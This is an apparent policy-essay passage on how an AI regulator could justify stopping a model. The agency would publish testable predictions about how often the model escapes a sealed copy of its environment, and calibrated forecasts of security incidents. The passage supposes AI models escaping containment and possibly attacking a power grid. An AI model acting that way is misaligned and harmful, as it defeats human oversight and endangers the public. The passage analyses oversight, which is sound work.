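Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who protects an AI agency's budget can expect similarly little credit.

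The agency can partly avoid this problem by predicting something it can observe while the order is in force. Suppose the agency thinks the model would escape from its original environment in 30 percent of attempts, while the company says 1 percent. Before anyone tests the model in a sealed copy of that environment, the agency publishes a prediction that the model will escape at least 3 times in 20 attempts.

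| If the true escape rate is | Chance of at least 3 escapes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 30 percent, as the agency believes | 96 percent |
| 1 percent, as the company believes | 0.1 percent |

The company would find it very hard to explain away three or more escapes. Fewer than three would be a reason to lift the order early. The agency shouldn't choose the test on its own, because it could pick one it already knew the model would fail. Even a correct prediction would show only that the model could escape, not that it would then have attacked the grid.

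To test that kind of judgment, the agency could also publish forecasts about models it allows to continue. Suppose it examines 50 models, stops none of them, and gives each a 10 percent chance of causing a reportable security incident within a year. If its forecasts are sound, about five models should cause one. If none did, the agency would be overestimating the risk, and if 20 did, it would be underestimating it. These forecasts would cover smaller harms than a blackout, but because the agency stopped none of the models, nobody could say that its orders had prevented the incidents it predicted.
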